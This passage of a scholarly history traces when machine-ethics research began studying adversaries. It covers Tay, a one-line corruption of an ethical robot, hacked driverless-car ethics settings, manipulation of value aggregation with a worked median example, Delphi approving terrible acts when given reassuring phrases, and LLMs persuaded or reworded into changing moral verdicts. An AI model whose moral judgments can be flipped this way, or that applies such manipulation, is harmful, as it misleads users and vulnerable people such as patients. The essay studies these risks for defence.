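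The 2016 paper opens with driverless cars and recent calls for "robust and beneficial AI", and it cites earlier work on ethical robots, including a paper by Briggs and Matthias Scheutz on robots that refuse orders. It never mentions Tay, which users corrupted by talking to it. Vanderelst and Winfield worried mainly about unscrupulous designers, who can simply reprogram a machine.

Tay may still have had some influence. The press covered it widely, and eleven weeks is enough time to change one line and repeat an experiment on robots that already work. Tay may have made an old question feel urgent, but a journalist had raised that question before Tay.

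### The seminar at Dagstuhl

Between Tay and the robot paper, some of the field's founders met in Germany for a seminar called *Engineering Moral Agents*, held from 29 May to 3 June 2016 (Schloss Dagstuhl, 2016). Winfield (2016), in a blog post of the same name, lists the participants as computer scientists, philosophers, logicians, engineers, a psychologist and a philosophical anthropologist. Susan and Michael Anderson attended, as did James Moor. The list doesn't mention any security researchers, although some of the computer scientists may have known about security.

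The published agenda was to build ethics into machines and check that it was there. *Engineering Moral Agents*, the seminar's report (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2016), summarises it as how to formalise, validate, verify and modify the ethics of moral machines. The agenda also includes how to regulate "(un)ethical machine behaviour", which could cover a corrupted robot, but the report's abstract doesn't name misuse as an issue.

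The discussions led to the 2017 paper by Charisi and colleagues, who call the possibility of intentional misuse "often overlooked" in their abstract. Nine people from eight universities wrote the paper, including Winfield and two more of the seminar's four organisers. Roman Yampolskiy, who had criticised machine ethics in 2013 and had since turned to the problem of human attackers, was also one of the nine.

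Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote seven of the eight works cited in the section on misuse. Four of the seven date from 2014 or 2015, before Tay. The eighth work is the robot paper by Vanderelst and Winfield. The field's first section on misuse in a general account of how to build ethical machines therefore relied entirely on earlier work by two of the paper's own authors.

Charisi and colleagues list many people and organizations that might build a malevolent AI on purpose, from armies and corporations to AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding. The list covers motives, which are only part of a threat model.

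Elsewhere in the paper, Charisi and colleagues still treat the user as well-meaning, as earlier work did. They suggest that the user of a care robot might configure its "ethics" settings, for instance to get more privacy. That is considerate if the user is the patient, but the same settings could help the relative who wants the medication robot to stay silent.

They also propose writing a robot's ethics in a standard, readable script so that regulators can inspect it, and say engineers must secure the script against hackers. Even if the script were secured against changes, an adversary who obtained a copy could still read it and work out exactly how low a figure to enter.

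### Hacked settings

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in a revised version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, kept the experiments and changed the conclusion. In 2016 they had still advocated ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse. Now they described three risks, in rising order of seriousness:

- A manufacturer might hide unethical behaviour in its robots to exploit vulnerable users. Their precedent is Volkswagen, which a scandal over diesel emissions engulfed in 2015. They saw no technical remedy, but thought that standards and the fear of exposure would help.
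- A user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Their remedy was to have no adjustable ethics settings at all.
- A hacker might change the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined somebody altering the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turning the cars into weapons.

The second remedy contradicts the suggestion about care robots that Winfield had endorsed a few months before. The remedy also denies more privacy to patients who honestly want it.

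To guard against hacking, Vanderelst and Winfield considered encrypting the rules or making the robot check them against a secure server. They doubted that either would stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys. In the 2016 version of their paper, a robot that failed the server check would shut down, while in the 2018 version it would carry on without its explicit ethics. An attacker who can't forge the rules may still be able to make the check fail, perhaps by unplugging the router. Which design is safer depends on what the attacker wants. The medication robot stops working and calls nobody under the first design, whereas under the second it keeps working but no longer weighs a refusal against the harm of a missed dose.

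Their most controversial claim is that explicit ethics makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable", because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a small number of rules. They concede that a hacker can also take over a car without such rules, but argue that turning that car into a weapon would be much harder. The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that somebody who can edit the code needs to change only one line to corrupt the robot's behaviour, but they don't test a robot without explicit ethics for comparison or measure how hard it is to gain access.

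Cave and colleagues took up the argument more cautiously. They agreed that moral reasoning might be especially easy to corrupt, and said that this would weigh heavily against building it into machines. But they pointed out that machines without it are also vulnerable, and that adding it could make some of them more resilient. A car that can recognise an order to drive into a crowd as wrong has some chance of refusing it. The same ability helps a hacker who has already reversed the sign, so that the car prefers actions it recognises as wrong.

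Cave and colleagues ended by asking how to stop people from corrupting ethical reasoning or using it to deceive, and suggested that regulators might confine it to low-risk uses. They didn't test a system. They cited the robot paper and Charisi and colleagues for the risk of corruption. Much of the new concern therefore goes back to a few connected people, particularly Winfield.

In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but was now "not so sure". He seems to have stayed unsure. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), his notes for a keynote talk, he calls the ethics of the humans who make and use robots a much more pressing concern than ethics for the robots.

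### Voting on a robot's values

People can interfere with the choice of a machine's values, as well as hack the machine afterwards to change them. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines proposals for AI systems that take their values from society as a whole. Baum says that writers on these proposals had largely overlooked manipulation and treated society's values as fixed and benign.

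Designers of such a system have to decide who counts (*standing*), how to find out what those people value (*measurement*), and how to combine the answers (*aggregation*). Baum asks how somebody could exploit each decision. He calls this *red teaming*, a term borrowed from security. Most of his examples come from politics. A designer can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or combine the answers the way politicians gerrymander voting districts. An outsider can intimidate people into staying away, spread false information, or break into the system and change the votes.

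The medication robot shows how much the details matter. It alerts a carer when twice the harm exceeds the weight on respect, which has been 3 so far. Suppose that a care home sets this weight by asking ten people and taking the average. Nine answer 3. The hostile relative answers 13, and the average becomes

$$\frac{9\times 3 + 13}{10} = 4.$$

For a drug with a harm of 2, the robot now compares 4 with 4 and stays silent. If the home uses the median instead, the weight stays at 3 and the robot sends the alert. The relative then has to attack standing, by adding eight false accounts that also answer 13. With nine answers of 3 and nine of 13, the median rises to 8 and the robot is silent again.

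Nobody in this case has altered a medical record or the robot's code. Baum also cites a 1970s result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite. Under common conditions, no voting system can remove every incentive to vote dishonestly, so better design can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Some influence on other people's values is clearly good, such as teaching ethics or making a sound argument. Baum argues that designers need a separate standard to tell good manipulation from bad, and that they can't get it by asking society, because manipulation may already have shaped its answer. In his most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, and another country responds by killing the first country's people. The AI would then faithfully apply the survivors' values, with no record that anything was wrong.

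Baum writes that the current practice is "effectively" to do nothing about manipulation. Bottom-up machine ethics had proposed that machines learn morality from people two decades before he raised the problem. Few such systems exist outside research, so he still raised it before they were widely deployed.

### Moral verdicts for the public

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Anyone could type a short description of an action into a web page and read Delphi's moral judgment of it. Its makers reported that people agreed with roughly 92% of its judgments in tests.

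Visitors soon published some of the system's offensive and absurd verdicts. Some found that it could be made to approve of a terrible act by adding a reassuring phrase, such as "if it makes everybody happy". The 92% figure measured average performance, while these visitors were looking for the worst case. The developers added warnings and revised the system.

Delphi was an explicit moral judge that the public could use, a kind of machine that had been missing before 2015. Hostile and mischievous users started using it almost at once, as they had with SmarterChild and Tay.

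General-purpose chatbots have since brought moral advice to far more people, and researchers have begun to measure how easily that advice shifts. In 2024 Allison Huang, Yulu Pi and Carlos Mougan had one language model try to persuade another to change its first decision in morally ambiguous scenarios. This sometimes worked, and how often depended on the model, the scenario and the length of the conversation. The experiment is close to modelling an adversary, because the persuading model can respond to the other's replies.

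Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that a model may change its advice without any persuasion, simply because the question is worded differently. They compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second study with 474 people, most models also leaned towards answering "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain, so a model may give opposite advice on the same dilemma. Somebody who wants a particular verdict could get it by choosing the right wording, though Cheung and colleagues weren't studying attackers.

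These studies get round a difficulty that partly excused the early builders, who couldn't count successful attacks when ethicists disagreed about the right answer. A tester can instead ask the same question with and without pressure and count the changes. For $N$ cases, where $x_i$ is the original question and $x_i'$ the same question under pressure, the share of changed verdicts is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)\big].$$

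The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 otherwise, and the formula doesn't include the correct answer $y$. Every change is a fault if the pressure is only flattery or rewording. But when the pressure includes a good argument, some changes may be improvements, and a model that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score of 0 even though it was impossible to correct.

The older kind of test remains popular. LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics* (2025), describe performance on moral dilemmas as the most common measure of whether a system is ethical. They object that philosophers designed dilemmas to expose tensions between theories and intuitions, not to supply correct answers for scoring a system.

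### What the order of events can separate

The prediction about learned systems fits the evidence worst. Guarini's network and the agent with a memory of past cases came years before 2015, and neither was studied with attackers, while Vanderelst and Winfield studied corruption in a robot that scored its options with an explicit formula. That robot also ran only in an arena with overhead cameras. Vanderelst and Winfield did have driverless cars in mind, which were close to being deployed, so the prospect of deployment may have mattered. But Arkin had designed for the battlefield and still left out adaptive enemies.

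Public release is a stronger explanation, but as with the early chatbots, it explains attacks much better than it explains research on attacks. The recorded attacks by strangers, on Tay and Delphi, came within hours or days of release. Yet Webb asked his question in 2014, before either system was released, and the robot paper appeared five years before Delphi.

The work could start without security specialists, since two roboticists ran the first experiments. News of attacks had no immediate effect. Researchers remotely took control of a Jeep in the summer of 2015, but the 2016 paper mentions hackers only in passing, and hacked cars appear in its argument only in the 2018 version. Specialists may have mattered more for the paper by Charisi and colleagues, though we can't tell from the order of events. That paper uses Tay as its main example and draws most of its literature from Yampolskiy,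 a co-author. He had published much of that literature before Tay, so he might have written the section anyway, but his co-authors might have been less willing to include it.

The record is also ambiguous about the role of moral philosophy. Cave and colleagues were mostly philosophers and wrote sensibly about corruption, but only after reading the robot paper, so we can't say whether they would have raised it unprompted. Dilemmas survived as the standard test, which suggests that habits from philosophy outlasted several of the other conditions, but may equally show that dilemmas are easy to produce and score.

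The shift to a less trusting view of people is harder to date than the other changes. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote about unscrupulous manufacturers, and Baum about rigged elections, but these passages are examples of the attention to adversaries that distrust is supposed to explain, so they can't also serve as evidence of the distrust. Testing the prediction would require separate evidence of what these writers thought of users beforehand, such as earlier design notes or interviews. Webb's question is the only evidence of that kind, and it is slight.

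Public concern about AI of every sort is another possible explanation, though none of the predictions mentions it. This concern grew quickly in 2015, and Vanderelst and Winfield gave it as a reason for their work. The Jeep hack, the Volkswagen scandal and Tay all followed within a year of the calls for robust AI that the two cite. These possible causes came so close together that the date of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot paper is consistent with nearly all of them. Delphi is no easier to interpret, because it was a learned system released to the public when attacks on such systems were already a large research field.
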